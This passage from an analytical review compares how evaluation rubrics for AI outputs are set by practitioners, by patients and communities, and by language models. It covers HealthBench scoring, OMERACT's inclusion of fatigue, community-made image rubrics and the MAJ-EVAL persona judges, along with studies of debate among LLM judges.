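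| Criterion | Points available | Met? | Points counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for emergency help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | No | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Mentions giving fluids to support blood pressure | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Recommends clotting factor with a specific dose | +8 | No | 0 |

The criteria the reply met add up to −3, and all the positive criteria add up to 25. This gives −3 / 25 = −0.12, so the reply scores 0 even though its advice about fluids was correct. Adding a line at the end telling the user to call for help would have avoided the penalty and raised the score to 7 / 25 = 0.28. Putting the same line at the beginning would have raised it to 17 / 25 = 0.68.

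A rubric with one point each for accuracy, completeness and clarity could not make these distinctions. The physicians weighted each error by the harm it could do, and treated a late call for help as much worse than an early one. This is the strongest argument for writing criteria case by case. A general question about good medical advice would probably not produce a criterion as specific as "in the first one or two sentences".

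The obvious disadvantage of having practitioners set the criteria is the amount of work. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 14% of HealthBench's criteria are reusable across cases. Physicians wrote each of the others for a single conversation, so a developer who adds a conversation also needs a physician to write criteria for it.

*GAPS* (2025), which proposes generating rubrics from clinical guidelines, objects that HealthBench's physicians set the criteria's weights by hand without a clear rationale. In the hemophilia example, a physician might reasonably ask why a specific dose is worth 8 points and fluids only 7. Such small differences rarely matter for a single reply, but across thousands of conversations they could favor one model's tendencies over another's.

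### Whose medicine the criteria describe

Physicians know their own setting, which may differ from the one where people use the model. Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, argue that HealthBench's reliance on expert opinion could build regional bias and individual clinicians' habits into its criteria. They also criticize the benchmark's sparse coverage of neglected tropical diseases. They propose linking each criterion to a clinical guideline and giving more weight to those with stronger evidence, but *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* (2026) points out that they have not tested this.

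Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rubric*, put HealthBench questions about sexual and reproductive health to Myna Bolo, a chatbot for women in an underserved community in Mumbai. The automated grader consistently scored its 244 answers low, including some that local healthcare providers rated highly. Asked about the law on breastfeeding in public, the chatbot replied that India does not prohibit it and suggested a shawl for privacy. It lost points because the criterion required it to mention US legal protections and differences between countries. For a question about which fish are safe in pregnancy, it recommended fish sold in India, such as rohu and katla, while the rubric listed fish from the American market.

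The breastfeeding question does not name a country, so a criterion about differences between countries suits a general chatbot whose user could be anywhere, but not one that serves only Mumbai. Whether the criterion is appropriate therefore depends on the product, even if every physician agrees on the facts.

One of the examples is less convincing. A woman who had given birth two weeks earlier wrote that she was crying every day and wanted medicine or a home remedy. Myna Bolo suggested herbal tea, warm milk, meditation and seeing a doctor. The criterion called for examples of antidepressants, but Dey and colleagues object that these need a prescription in India and that the chatbot is not supposed to recommend medication. That objection is fair, but physicians in any country might still want a more urgent response to possible postpartum depression. Dey and colleagues also do not report how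 many of the low scores came from regional assumptions, and both people who reviewed the answers were among the paper's authors.

One solution is to write criteria for a particular country. *ClinConsensus* (2026) does this for Chinese medical practice, with 2,500 cases and 30 physician-curated criteria for each. Dey and colleagues would instead keep HealthBench as a common base and add checks that credit answers valid in the user's region. This would preserve some of the comparability that researchers want from shared criteria, but someone with local knowledge would still have to write and update the checks.

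In 2026, OpenAI released its own successor to HealthBench, HealthBench Professional, which is adapted for clinicians rather than for a region. It came out together with a version of ChatGPT for clinicians, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. The benchmark covers consultations, documentation and medical research, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 did better on it than physicians with unlimited time and web access. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), it has 525 cases, each with physicians' criteria as in the original, and its main score adjusts for the length of the reply. Without this adjustment, a model could meet more criteria just by writing more. Length was also a concern in Mumbai, where many of the original HealthBench criteria called for long explanations, but the chatbot's users preferred brief, clear next steps.

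Kaul and Khurshid examined the 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional, and their findings complicate the case for practitioners. About 86% of the criteria about clinical facts or decisions came directly from a passage in a guideline or similar authoritative document, whereas studies of actual care generally find that clinicians follow guidelines only 55% to 60% of the time. Kaul and Khurshid suspect that physicians given an abstract grading task fall back on official documents instead of using the full range of their experience.

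The two figures measure different things, so the gap between them proves little. A physician who puts a guideline's advice in a rubric but does not always follow it may be describing better care than she has time to give. But the 86% matters by itself, because if most of the clinical criteria are already in published documents, writing criteria case by case may collect less unwritten knowledge than its supporters hope. The physicians would still have contributed by deciding which advice applied to each case and how many points it was worth.

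This also complicates the proposal to base criteria on guidelines. Mutisya and colleagues see guidelines as protection against personal and regional habits, while Kaul and Khurshid consider them slow to change and too simple for unusual patients. Both could be right, since a criterion from a local guideline would have helped the Mumbai chatbot but probably would not have identified the drug causing the swollen feet.

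### One set of criteria for every conversation

In PatientAgentBench, a test by Vatanparvar and colleagues at Amazon, AI agents talk to simulated patients and use tools for tasks such as booking appointments and requesting prescriptions. The team applies the same 102 criteria to every conversation instead of writing a new rubric for each. The criteria fall under six dimensions, including clinical safety and triage quality, which is how well the agent judges how urgently a patient needs care and where.

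Clinicians had a smaller role in setting these criteria than in setting HealthBench's. The team chose the six dimensions after consulting its own clinical staff and reviewing the literature. Clinicians reviewed the individual criteria and supplied the rules behind the most sensitive ones. Eight licensed clinicians scored a sample of 75 conversations after three practice rounds, in which they first scored too generously and then overcorrected. The team used disagreements between these clinicians and its LLM judges to find and revise ambiguous wording.

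Reviewing draft criteria takes less time than writing them from scratch, but reviewers may not notice what the draft leaves out. The criteria also have to be general enough to fit any patient. A shared rubric can require an agent to recommend care that matches the severity of the symptoms, but it cannot specify a dose of clotting factor. The LLM judges therefore receive the patient's full record and have to infer what the general criterion means in that case.

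Practitioners' knowledge still makes a visible difference. All ten models had pass rates between 93% and 100% on task completion, so a rubric based on that alone would barely have separated them. On triage quality, pass rates ranged from 32% to 88%, largely because agents handled administrative requests without first asking about symptoms. Clinicians know that a routine request can come from someone who needs urgent care, but a patient who asks for an appointment and gets one has no obvious reason to complain.

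Clinicians also helped to set the weights, which range from 2.0 for clinical safety down to 0.9 for conversational quality and add up to 8.3. Each dimension gets a score from 1 to 5, and a critical error such as missing an emergency means a 1 on safety. Suppose that an agent makes such an error and gets full marks on everything else:

overall score = (2.0 × 1 + 6.3 × 5) / 8.3 = 33.5 / 8.3 ≈ 4.04

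The agent still averages more than 4 out of 5. Vatanparvar and colleagues acknowledge that the overall score is only for ranking and that users should check safety separately. HealthBench's negative points can cancel the credit for everything else in a reply, as they did in the hemophilia case. Two rubrics based on the same clinical judgment about emergencies can therefore give a dangerous reply very different scores.

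### When experts' time is short

Observing a team at work can show what happens to criteria after people describe them in interviews and workshops. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) reports a 12-week study of a university team building a chatbot to advise instructors on teaching. One researcher joined the team, observed it for about 71 hours, read its messages, and interviewed the developers and the teaching consultants who served as experts.

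The three developers first drafted criteria from online advice about good practice, but found them too generic. They then held three 90-minute workshops, each with two experts. The experts edited the draft, compared some of the chatbot's replies with an LLM judge's scores, and tried the chatbot themselves. The workshops made the criteria more descriptive but did not change their structure.

Part of the reason was that the experts found the task confusing. They had to judge criteria that one model would use to judge another, and several kept assessing the chatbot instead. One said it took a while to work out "what we were actually evaluating". Another wanted to see the criteria beforehand, to have time to connect them to their own work. The experts also couldn't immediately see how changing a criterion affected the judge's scores, so they couldn't tell whether new wording had fixed a problem.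 With more time, they might also have changed their minds about the criteria, because people's standards often shift as they grade more outputs, which is called criteria drift.

The team next asked experts to score the chatbot's replies. The experts had to read whole conversations, decide which criteria applied, and justify every rating, which soon proved too tedious. The developers took over the scoring, reasoning that after working with the experts they had a fair idea of how the experts would score. They may have been right, but Szymanski and colleagues do not report a test of this, and the developers had earlier turned to the experts because they lacked this knowledge.

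The developers also began to decide which criteria mattered. They were comparing their chatbot with a standard GPT model, so they looked for criteria on which the two scored differently. The technical lead explained that a criterion might not be important if nearly all its scores were perfect. This makes sense for choosing between two models, but it is a poor way to decide what a chatbot must do. If both models keep a client's information confidential, they will get the same score for confidentiality, but an instructor seeking advice about a failing class would still want that criterion in the rubric.

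Observation also has limits. Szymanski and colleagues studied one small team at one university. The observer belonged to the team, specialized in evaluating language models with experts, and led the analysis without a second coder to check it. But interviews alone might have missed the gradual transfer of decisions from experts to developers, because nobody planned it.

Trust also affected what the experts were willing to share. The developers originally wanted to record real consultations between the experts and university instructors, which would have been the best evidence of how the experts work, but dropped the plan because recording could have damaged the trust those meetings depend on. Instead, eighteen experts typed replies to a simulated instructor. One of them remarked on handing over "all my tips and tricks" to a system that might take over the job. Experts said they were more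 comfortable because the project belonged to their own university, and that they would have hesitated to do the same for a company. A commercial developer may therefore get less of the unwritten knowledge that makes practitioners worth asking.

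## The case for criteria set by patients, students and communities

The case for asking recipients is that they notice things professionals overlook and have to live with the result. Teachers and clinicians who set criteria are also judging on behalf of other people. A teacher who rejects a complete algebra hint is predicting how it will affect her students, and a clinician who approves a summary is predicting what the patient will take from it. These predictions may often be right, but a student knows whether a hint that gives only the next step still leaves her stuck, and a patient knows which symptom ruins his week, even if he has never mentioned it to a doctor.

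### How patients brought fatigue into arthritis research

Medical researchers faced this question long before language models existed. Around 1990, European and North American trials of drugs for rheumatoid arthritis, a chronic inflammatory joint disease, measured different outcomes, so their results were hard to combine. In *OMERACT* (2007), Tugwell, Boers and colleagues describe Outcome Measures in Rheumatology (OMERACT), a network that two of them helped start in 1992 to solve this problem. Every two years, it holds a conference where participants review evidence, discuss it in small groups and vote.

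Its first conference led to a *core outcome set*, a minimum list of outcomes that every trial should measure. *Outcome measures in rheumatoid arthritis randomised trials over the last 50 years* (Kirkham, Boers and colleagues, 2013) lists the outcomes ratified in 1994: tender joints, swollen joints, pain, physical disability, blood markers of inflammation, and overall assessments by the physician and the patient. Trials lasting a year or more also had to X-ray the joints.

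Patients already reported their own pain, but doctors and methodologists had agreed on the core set without them, as Kirwan, Heilberg and colleagues (2003) explain. In 2002, OMERACT invited 11 patients from seven countries to a workshop, where they named fatigue, disturbed sleep and a sense of well-being as important parts of the disease that the core set left out.

Because eleven people might have been unusual, researchers had sent a list of outcomes raised in focus groups to 323 patients at three UK centers by the 2004 conference. *Incorporating the Patient Perspective into Outcome Assessment in Rheumatoid Arthritis* (Kirwan, Hewlett and colleagues, 2005) reports that fatigue and well-being ranked behind pain and independence but ahead of joint symptoms. Interviews suggested that doctors had missed this because most patients did not discuss fatigue with a clinician, and those who did felt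 ignored. One said that the doctor "just sort of pooh-poohed it". Even a skilled clinician could leave fatigue out of a rubric if patients seldom brought it up.

Researchers then tested whether fatigue told them anything that the core set did not. Kirwan, Minnock and colleagues (2007), in *Patient Perspective*, describe the method. For each measure, they calculated how much of its variation the other measures could not predict, and expressed this as a share of the total:

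relative unexplained variance = 100 × unexplained variance of one measure / sum of the unexplained variances of all measures

In three sets of trial data, fatigue's share was 22%, 27% and 13%, about as large as the shares of the established measures. Its share would have been close to zero if fatigue only duplicated pain and swelling. The 13% came from by far the largest set, with 1,043 patients, where fatigue had the same share as swollen joints.

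Random error is also unpredictable, so a badly worded question about fatigue could get a high share on this test. But in three studies, fatigue scores changed more after treatment, relative to their spread, than disability scores did. That would be unlikely if the fatigue scores were mostly random error.

At the 2006 conference, 89% of voters agreed that future studies should measure fatigue "whenever possible", in addition to the core set. Later accounts made this sound more decisive. Kirwan, Newman and colleagues (2009) wrote in *Progress on Incorporating the Patient Perspective in Outcome Assessment in Rheumatology* that fatigue had joined the core set. Kirwan and de Wit (2011) added in *What have we learned from a decade of patient involvement in OMERACT* that trials now measured it widely.

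Kirkham and colleagues found less change. Patients had persuaded the conference that fatigue mattered, but only 4 of the 19 trials in the sample published since 2007 reported it. Some of those trials probably began before the vote. Neither the American nor the European professional body had ratified an updated core set. The original core set had a much larger effect. Among shorter trials of disease-modifying drugs, the share reporting all seven outcomes rose from 27% before its publication to 85% afterwards.

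The OMERACT case concerns drug trials, but the same omission could easily occur in a rubric for generated text. If a developer based a rubric for clinical summaries on the 1994 list, a summary could get full marks without mentioning that the patient was too exhausted to work.

Patients in such projects usually accept what experts have written. In *Validation of the International Classification of Functioning, Disability and Health*, focus groups of patients confirmed nearly all of the experts' long list of categories for rheumatoid arthritis and raised 66 that were not on it. Developers with little time might therefore learn most by asking recipients what a professional rubric leaves out.

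### From reactions to images to a rubric

Johnson and colleagues went further and had recipients supply the criteria from the start, for judging AI-generated images of objects that matter to their communities. They worked with 10 blind or low-vision people in the UK, nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala, two states in southern India. The UK participants discussed the guide cane, which a blind person holds diagonally across the body to detect obstacles, and the braille notetaker, an electronic device for reading and writing braille. Those from Tamil Nadu discussed the Pallanguzhi, a board game, and the Mridangam, a drum. Those from Kerala discussed the Kasavu saree, which is white and gold, and the Chundan Vallam, or snake boat, a long racing boat.

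A facilitator first showed participants a series of images and asked whether each was fit to show to the public. Most were AI-generated, but some were real photographs. Blind participants heard a description of each image and could ask a sighted partner of their choice about it. The Indian participants met in groups of four or five, so they could challenge one another's answers.

The facilitator then asked for reasons. For example, participants who objected that a cane looked like a walking stick explained that walking sticks are mainly for sighted people. Finally, participants listed the features that mattered most and said which ones could vary.

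The researchers turned these discussions into rubrics. They separated the features people had mentioned from their reasons, and dropped any feature that participants disagreed about strongly or considered less essential. Red reflective tape on the cane, for instance, divided the participants, so the rubric does not mention it. The researchers wrote the remaining features as yes-or-no criteria and grouped them by reason. This is the rubric for the guide cane:

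| Reason | Criteria |
|---|---|
| A blind person must be able to use it | The cane is not deformed |
| | The handle is not curved |
| | It is shaped like a long stick, about five feet |
| | The body has white sections |
| | There is a tip at the bottom |
| Nobody should confuse it with an object used mainly by sighted people | It is not a wooden walking stick |
| | It has no decorative stripes, like a candy cane |

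An image passes only if it meets all seven criteria, so one curved handle is enough to fail an otherwise perfect cane.

Participants in all three communities gave similar reasons. They asked whether the object would work and whether people would recognize it. The leather straps along the Mridangam are used to tune it, so a drum without them would be useless to a musician. One participant said that if a Kasavu saree lacks the white and gold, "then it's just a saree".

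Johnson and colleagues argue that communities also have a right to decide how others depict them, even when experts or models know the facts. A professional who teaches blind people to use canes could probably have written much of the cane rubric, but technical knowledge would not settle which keyboard to show on a notetaking device, since real ones may have either a standard keyboard or a braille one. Blind participants consistently preferred images with braille keyboards, which fitted their campaign for more public spending on accessible technology. However, the final rubric accepts either keyboard, so the clearest example of a community's preference had no effect on the scores.

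### What GPT-4o wrote for the same objects

For comparison, the team asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to write a rubric for each object. Some of its rubrics were close to the participants'. For example, its rubric for the Kasavu saree differed mainly in allowing silk as well as cotton.

The notetaker rubric was much worse. It called for the device to resemble an electronic notepad and include "a screen or output display for visual feedback", which is no use to a blind person. Braille is readable only when the dots form cells of the right size, but the rubric described it simply as rows of raised dots, so an image could satisfy that description and still show nonsense.

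GPT-4o's rubric for images of canes required a red band near the bottom. Participants had explained that red tape often means the user is both deaf and blind, so this criterion would have failed accurate images of ordinary guide canes. For the snake boat, GPT-4o's rubric included decorations such as colorful flags, while participants wanted a plain wooden bow.

The comparison is limited because the team took only one rubric per object from a model that is now old, and because the lead researcher judged the differences with colleagues from the communities, who knew which rubrics were their own. Even without a blind trial, though, requiring a screen is clearly a mistake.

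### How well the rubrics and the automated judge worked

To check the rubrics, researchers applied them by hand to the 84 workshop images and compared the results with the participants' majority opinion. The two matched on 90% of the images of assistive devices and 83% of the Indian ones. This is weak evidence, as Johnson and colleagues acknowledge, because the rubrics came from what participants had said about those same images. Some of the agreement was also easy to achieve, since all 16 drum images failed the drum rubric and participants had rejected 14 of them.

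Participants disagreed on 33% of all the images and on 63% of those showing the board game. No rubric could have satisfied everyone, and a majority vote does not show how close some decisions were.

The team then generated 50 new images of each object with five image models. The researcher who had run the workshops on an object labeled its images, and GPT-4o judged them with the same rubric. A second researcher, who had not met the participants, also applied the rubric.

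| Object | Passed by workshop researcher | Passed by GPT-4o | GPT-4o's agreement with workshop researcher | Kappa | Second researcher's agreement with workshop researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 0.67 | 64% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 0.27 | 88% |
| Pallanguzhi | 18% | 12% | 78% | 0.14 | 92% |
| Mridangam | 10% | 21% | 84% | 0.40 | 94% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 21% | 88% | 0.57 | 94% |
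| Chundan Vallam | 0% | 17% | 83% | 0.00 | 100% |

GPT-4o agreed with the workshop researcher on 78% to 88% of the images, but the researcher accepted so few that a judge that rejected everything would have done better on all three sets, matching the researcher on 92% of the notetakers, 90% of the drums and all the boats. The kappas, which can be calculated from the three columns before them, correct for this and range from zero to 0.67. The researcher accepted none of the boats, while GPT-4o accepted 17%.

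GPT-4o's agreement with the researcher varied by criterion. They agreed on 98% of images about whether a cane had white sections, but on fewer than half the images for 10% of the 48 criteria. The researcher found valid braille in 10% of the notetaker images, while GPT-4o found it in 66%. GPT-4o also passed nearly all the canes that the researcher considered deformed. It could still reject many bad images because an image with several faults fails if the judge notices any one of them.

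Many of the criteria that GPT-4o applied badly were among those that participants cared about most. This is a serious problem for the approach. People who know braille can add a criterion that a model would have left out, but it does little good if the judge cannot tell real braille from random dots.

On guide canes, the second researcher agreed with the workshop researcher only 64% of the time, less often than GPT-4o did. Some of the disagreement came from ambiguous wording. "Sections that are a white color" was meant to include a cane with one white section, but the second researcher thought it required at least two. The saree rubric prohibited "heavy embellishments", which the second researcher took to mean any embellishment, while the workshop researcher remembered that participants had been happy with a patterned border. Sample images or clearer wording might have prevented both misunderstandings.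 The participants did not label the new images, so their view of the borderline cases is unknown.

All these models are now old, so their scores should not be taken as estimates of what current ones can do. Image generators were already improving during the study. GPT Image-1, the newest of the five, produced acceptable guide canes 90% of the time, compared with 40% across all five, although it too failed on every boat. A newer judge might recognize valid braille more reliably, and a developer could test this by running it on the same images with the same rubrics.

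### Whom the participants represent

The most obvious objection is that these groups are tiny. Four people supplied the criteria for the snake boat. The researchers recruited the Indian participants through their own social networks, and all of them spoke English and were under 55. Johnson and colleagues reply that they treated participants as experts on their own experience, not as representatives of everyone in Kerala or every blind person in Britain, and that they do not claim the rubrics hold for a whole community. That is a fair defense of the study, but a company that used the boat rubric to filter images for the public would need a stronger one, because it would be applying four people's criteria on behalf of millions.

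Medical researchers have had a small group propose criteria and a larger one review them, as they did with fatigue. In *International Consortium for Health Outcome Measurement Set of Outcomes That Matter*, 630 people with inflammatory arthritis from five countries reviewed a proposed set of outcomes. About 81% thought it covered everything relevant, while 12.6% said psychological well-being was missing. A developer could use a similar survey to check whether a rubric from one workshop had a serious gap, which would cost much less than running dozens of workshops.

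Even when more patients take part, organizers still have to choose whom to invite. OMERACT's organizers found their first patients through personal contacts, partly because they wanted people who could speak up at a scientific conference. Kirwan and colleagues admitted in 2003 that future meetings should include patients from a wider range of backgrounds, but thought that success would still depend on patients with a special interest in measurement. OMERACT (2026) now offers patient partners a glossary and online lessons on how to develop outcome sets. Training helps patients argue with professionals, but it may also make them less like the patients who never attend. These differences probably did not distort the result for fatigue, since *Progress since OMERACT 6 on including patient perspective in rheumatoid arthritis* (2005) reports that patients in several European countries gave it similar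 importance.

Minorities within a community are harder to protect. Johnson and colleagues warn that dropping contested criteria can favor the dominant view, and the cane rubric shows how this can happen. It prohibits decorative stripes but doesn't mention red tape, so a rater who didn't know what red bands mean could fail an accurate image of a deafblind person's cane. A deafblind participant might have asked for an explicit exception. Professionals have such disagreements too, and how to resolve them is a separate problem.

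Critics also object that participation can be symbolic, with researchers collecting people's knowledge while making all the decisions themselves. Johnson's team chose the objects, decided which criteria to keep and wrote the rubrics after a single round of workshops. UK participants received £75 for a session of 45 to 90 minutes, while those in India received a 500-rupee voucher, worth less than £5, for two hours. The team's only explanation is that pay depended on location.

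Johnson and colleagues describe their method as consultation and concede that it could become exploitative if researchers misuse the results or pay too little. They also warn that participants may never see better images in return. They argue that short workshops demand less of people who may already be marginalized, and that no company could hold long ones with thousands of communities. They suggest that communities could start by correcting a rubric written by a language model, with full workshops only where the model gets the object badly wrong. This would work well for the notetaker, where the error is obvious to any user. It might work less well for preferences such as the braille keyboard, which came up when people discussed what the images meant to them.

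OMERACT gives patients more power. According to *Practical guidance for engaging patients in health research, treatment guidelines*, patients share decisions with professionals throughout a project and have full voting rights at the conference. By 2006 they had also elected their own executive, whose chair was to sit on OMERACT's steering group. A developer could copy this by giving patients or students a vote on the final rubric, including which criteria to drop and how much each one counts. These voters would also need some say in how the developer used the scores, or their criteria could be approved but often go unused, like fatigue, which won 89% of the vote but appeared in 4 of 19 trials.

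## The case for criteria derived by language models

Asking people for criteria takes a lot of their time, as it did for both HealthBench and the university chatbot project. A small company that wants to evaluate a new reading app next month is unlikely to organize a summit of parents and teachers first.

But researchers have already interviewed many parents, teachers, clinicians and patients and published what they said. A language model can read those studies in minutes, propose criteria for any task they are relevant to, and cite the evidence for each criterion so that a person can check it. GPT-4o had no such studies to draw on when it wrote the rubric that required a screen on a braille notetaker, and a single interview with a blind user might have prevented the mistake.

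### From interview studies to a panel of personas

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a system called MAJ-EVAL in *Multi-Agent-as-Judge*, which Chen and colleagues (2026) later published in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics. In the 2025 version, MAJ-EVAL judges AI-written questions and answers for parents to use while reading storybooks with children aged 3 to 6, and AI-written summaries that combine the findings of several medical studies.

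A person first chooses the source papers. Chen and colleagues looked for interview studies cited by the paper that introduced each dataset, then searched Google Scholar for recent ones. They chose three papers for storybooks and two for medicine.

The model reads each paper and lists the stakeholders it mentions, what each group wants from the content, and the evidence for each item. Chen and colleagues call these items dimensions, but many are specific enough to be criteria. One item for parents is that questions should stimulate creativity, critical thinking and curiosity instead of asking children to recall facts. The evidence is that parents had criticized AI tools for being rigid and limiting active thinking.

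After merging similar groups, the model invents a persona for each item, with a name, age, job, personality and relationships, and rewrites the item as that person's view. One published persona is a parent named Rachel Bennett, a 35-year-old marketing professional with two children, who wants story questions to bring in real-world knowledge. The item about curiosity would produce another parent, whose background and demand would both differ from hers.

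Separate copies of the model then play the personas. Each persona first scores the output alone, then reads the scores and comments of the others in its group and may reply or change its score. A coordinating model chooses which persona speaks next. When no persona has anything to add, another model summarizes the group's agreements and disagreements. The system averages the scores within each group and then across groups.

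In one example, the question is "what do you use to cut hay?" and the answer is "a mower." Three teacher personas scored this pair 5, 4 and 4. The one who gave it 5 liked short, direct questions for children this age, and the other two wanted a follow-up question that would make the child think. Their average of 4.33 was close to the human experts' 4.56, while two rival LLM evaluators each gave it 3. A parent persona built on the curiosity item could reasonably have scored it lower, since the answer is a single fact.

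Chen and colleagues estimate that extracting criteria from two papers and having four groups score one output costs about $0.42. Extraction happens only once, so by the same arithmetic each further output would cost about $0.22. That is expensive for an LLM judge but far cheaper than a panel of experts.

### How closely MAJ-EVAL matched human ratings

Chen and colleagues tested MAJ-EVAL on 70 storybook question-answer pairs and 102 medical summaries that human experts had already rated. They ran it with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-235B, both now old models.

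They compared it with ROUGE-L and with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare an output's meaning with that of a reference text. They also compared it with G-Eval, a single LLM judge, and ChatEval, an earlier debating system with generic roles such as "Critic". G-Eval and ChatEval each ran on three models, making eight baselines in all. The table gives Spearman's rho, a rank correlation with the same range as Kendall's tau.

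| What the experts rated | MAJ-EVAL (Claude) | MAJ-EVAL (Qwen) | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Storybook questions: overall** | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.36 (ChatEval) |
| Grammar | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.32 (ROUGE-L) |
| Whether the answer fits the question | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.39 (G-Eval) |
| Use of the story plus outside knowledge | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.34 (ChatEval) |
| Suitability for young children | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.25 (G-Eval) |
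| **Medical summaries: overall** | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.34 (G-Eval, ChatEval) |
| Fluency | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.25 (ChatEval) |
| Population, intervention and outcome | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.31 (G-Eval) |
| Direction of the treatment's effect | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.32 (G-Eval) |
| Strength of the evidence | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.28 (ChatEval) |

The better version of MAJ-EVAL beat every rival on both overall ratings and on four of the eight separate dimensions. This is a demanding test, because MAJ-EVAL had to beat the best of eight rivals on each measure. When compared only with rivals that also ran on Claude, the Claude version won on six of the eight dimensions.

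Its clearest success was suitability for young children, which parents and teachers should be good at judging. It lost clearly on grammar. Chen and colleagues suggest that the personas cared more about educational value, and recommend simpler evaluators for surface qualities such as grammar. It also lost on whether a summary had the same population, intervention and outcome as the reference summary. They argue that metrics based on similarity suit this task better, but the best rival was G-Eval, which does not measure similarity.

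None of these correlations is high, and the samples are small. With 70 pairs, a correlation of 0.47 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.26 to 0.63, so gaps of 0.01 or 0.02 in the table mean very little.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the detailed personas mattered by replacing them with one-sentence roles, such as a preschool teacher who often reads to her students. On storybooks, the overall correlation fell only from 0.47 to 0.43 with Claude and from 0.43 to 0.42 with Qwen. The simple roles still beat every rival, so reading the papers added little. Reading them seems to have added more on medical summaries, where the correlation fell from about 0.40 to 0.30 with Claude and from 0.39 to 0.24 with Qwen. But the detailed personas also had invented biographies, so this test cannot isolate the effect of the extracted criteria.

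### Whose criteria the test rewarded

The main weakness of these tests is that the experts rated dimensions chosen by the builders of each dataset, and curiosity was not one of them. If two storybook questions were equally good on all four rated dimensions, but only one would start a conversation between parent and child, the experts' ratings would be the same for both. An evaluator that preferred the livelier question would do worse on this test, even if every parent preferred that question too.

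The results can therefore show that MAJ-EVAL comes closer than the other methods to the researchers' criteria, but not that the criteria it extracted are better or that parents would recognize them as their own. Chen and colleagues call for datasets rated by a wider range of stakeholders.

Chen and colleagues' interpretation of one poor result has the same problem. The ratings from a group of language-researcher personas moved further from the human ratings during debate, because the group began to consider vocabulary and how well a question supports inference. Chen and colleagues argue that such additions enrich the evaluation. They may be right, but if they count closer agreement with the experts as success and weaker agreement as enrichment, no result could count against the method.

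The task description also gave the model some of the researchers' criteria: questions should be grammatical, suit reading with children aged 3 to 6, and go beyond the story to real-world knowledge. One of the six items that the model extracted for parents cites this description as its evidence, so a requirement from the researchers was attributed to parents. Access to the researchers' criteria does not explain all of MAJ-EVAL's advantage, because G-Eval did worse overall even though its prompt contained the rated dimensions themselves.

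Other items are hard to use as criteria. One is that some parents lack the time or skill to talk with a child about a story, which is useful to know but is not something a question can satisfy. Another, for clinicians, requires evidence that matches the patient's age and other illnesses. It came from a study of doctors checking advice about particular patients, but the summaries in the test are not about any one patient. A person could remove such items in a few minutes, so it is worth having someone read the list before a model scores with it.

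Another concern is that there are few papers, and all three storybook papers share authors with MAJ-EVAL, as does the paper that introduced the storybook dataset. Neither medical paper does, although one shares an author with the medical dataset. Overlapping groups of people studied the parents, chose the rating dimensions and built the evaluator, so some agreement among these pieces of work is to be expected. The case would be more convincing if another team got similar results with papers by other researchers.

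Even with many more papers, a model could find only what earlier researchers had asked about and written down. A model given the arthritis trials of the 1990s would probably have left fatigue out of its criteria, as the doctors did.

### Whether debate among judges helps

MAJ-EVAL takes criteria from papers and has several copies of a model debate the scores, but either idea could be used without the other. Surveys of the field have favored debate. *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) lists four multi-agent systems, including MAJ-EVAL and ChatEval, that reportedly agreed with people more closely than single judges did. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) argues that several agents can reduce the bias of a single evaluator by dividing up the criteria and raising objections.

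In Chen and colleagues' own test, debate brought 15 of 20 stakeholder groups closer to the human ratings. It increased agreement among the personas in all 11 groups that used Claude, but reduced it in eight of the nine that used Qwen. The prompt told every persona not to repeat the others' evaluations, which may have artificially prolonged some disagreements.

Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Consensus* that debate made scores worse. They used 600 Korean essays and 700 news summaries from SummEval, all with human scores from 1 to 5 on each criterion. In their main debate, they told one copy of a model to be strict and another to be lenient. Each scored the text, read the other's score and reasons, and could revise its own score in four further rounds. The final score was the average of the two.

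Song and colleagues also tried a strict judge alone, a debate between two neutral judges, and a strict-lenient debate in which the judges saw each other's reasons but not each other's scores. The table shows averages over six models. "Error" is the root-mean-square error, which measures the typical distance from the human score in points and gives extra weight to large misses.

| Setup | Essays: error | Essays: rank correlation | Summaries: error | Summaries: rank correlation |
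|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neutral judge | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| One strict judge | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Debate, two neutral judges | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Debate, strict and lenient | 0.94 | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| Same debate, numbers hidden | 1.04 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.37 |

The single neutral judge did best on every measure, and the strict role caused most of the strict-lenient debate's poorer results. The essays averaged 3.49 from human raters, 3.35 from the single judge and 2.90 from the strict-lenient debate. The debate's average was well below the midpoint between the strict and lenient judges' scores when they worked alone, so the strict judge had more influence on the outcome. A debate between two neutral judges avoided most of this bias but still did not improve on the single judge.

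Song and colleagues did not test MAJ-EVAL, so these results do not refute it. They used fairly small models, and their judges differed in severity, whereas MAJ-EVAL's personas differ in what they look for. But the personas may differ in severity too. MAJ-EVAL includes both a professor of education and a four-year-old, and a model playing the professor could easily mark harder than one playing the child. Chen and colleagues reported only correlations, which would not show whether a whole panel had scored too low.

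Other recent work suggests that debate does not reliably improve a judge. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) had a panel of three agents running on one model check whether evidence supported a claim. The panel did reliably better than a single agent on two datasets and reliably worse on one, with inconclusive results on three others. The single agent used a different variant of the model, so debate may not have caused the differences. Still, Ji's explanation seems relevant to personas: agents that share a model and the same evidence can change their threshold for accepting a claim, but they gain no independent information. Thirty personas would draw only on one model's existing knowledge and a few papers, while each new teacher in a focus group adds experience with different children.

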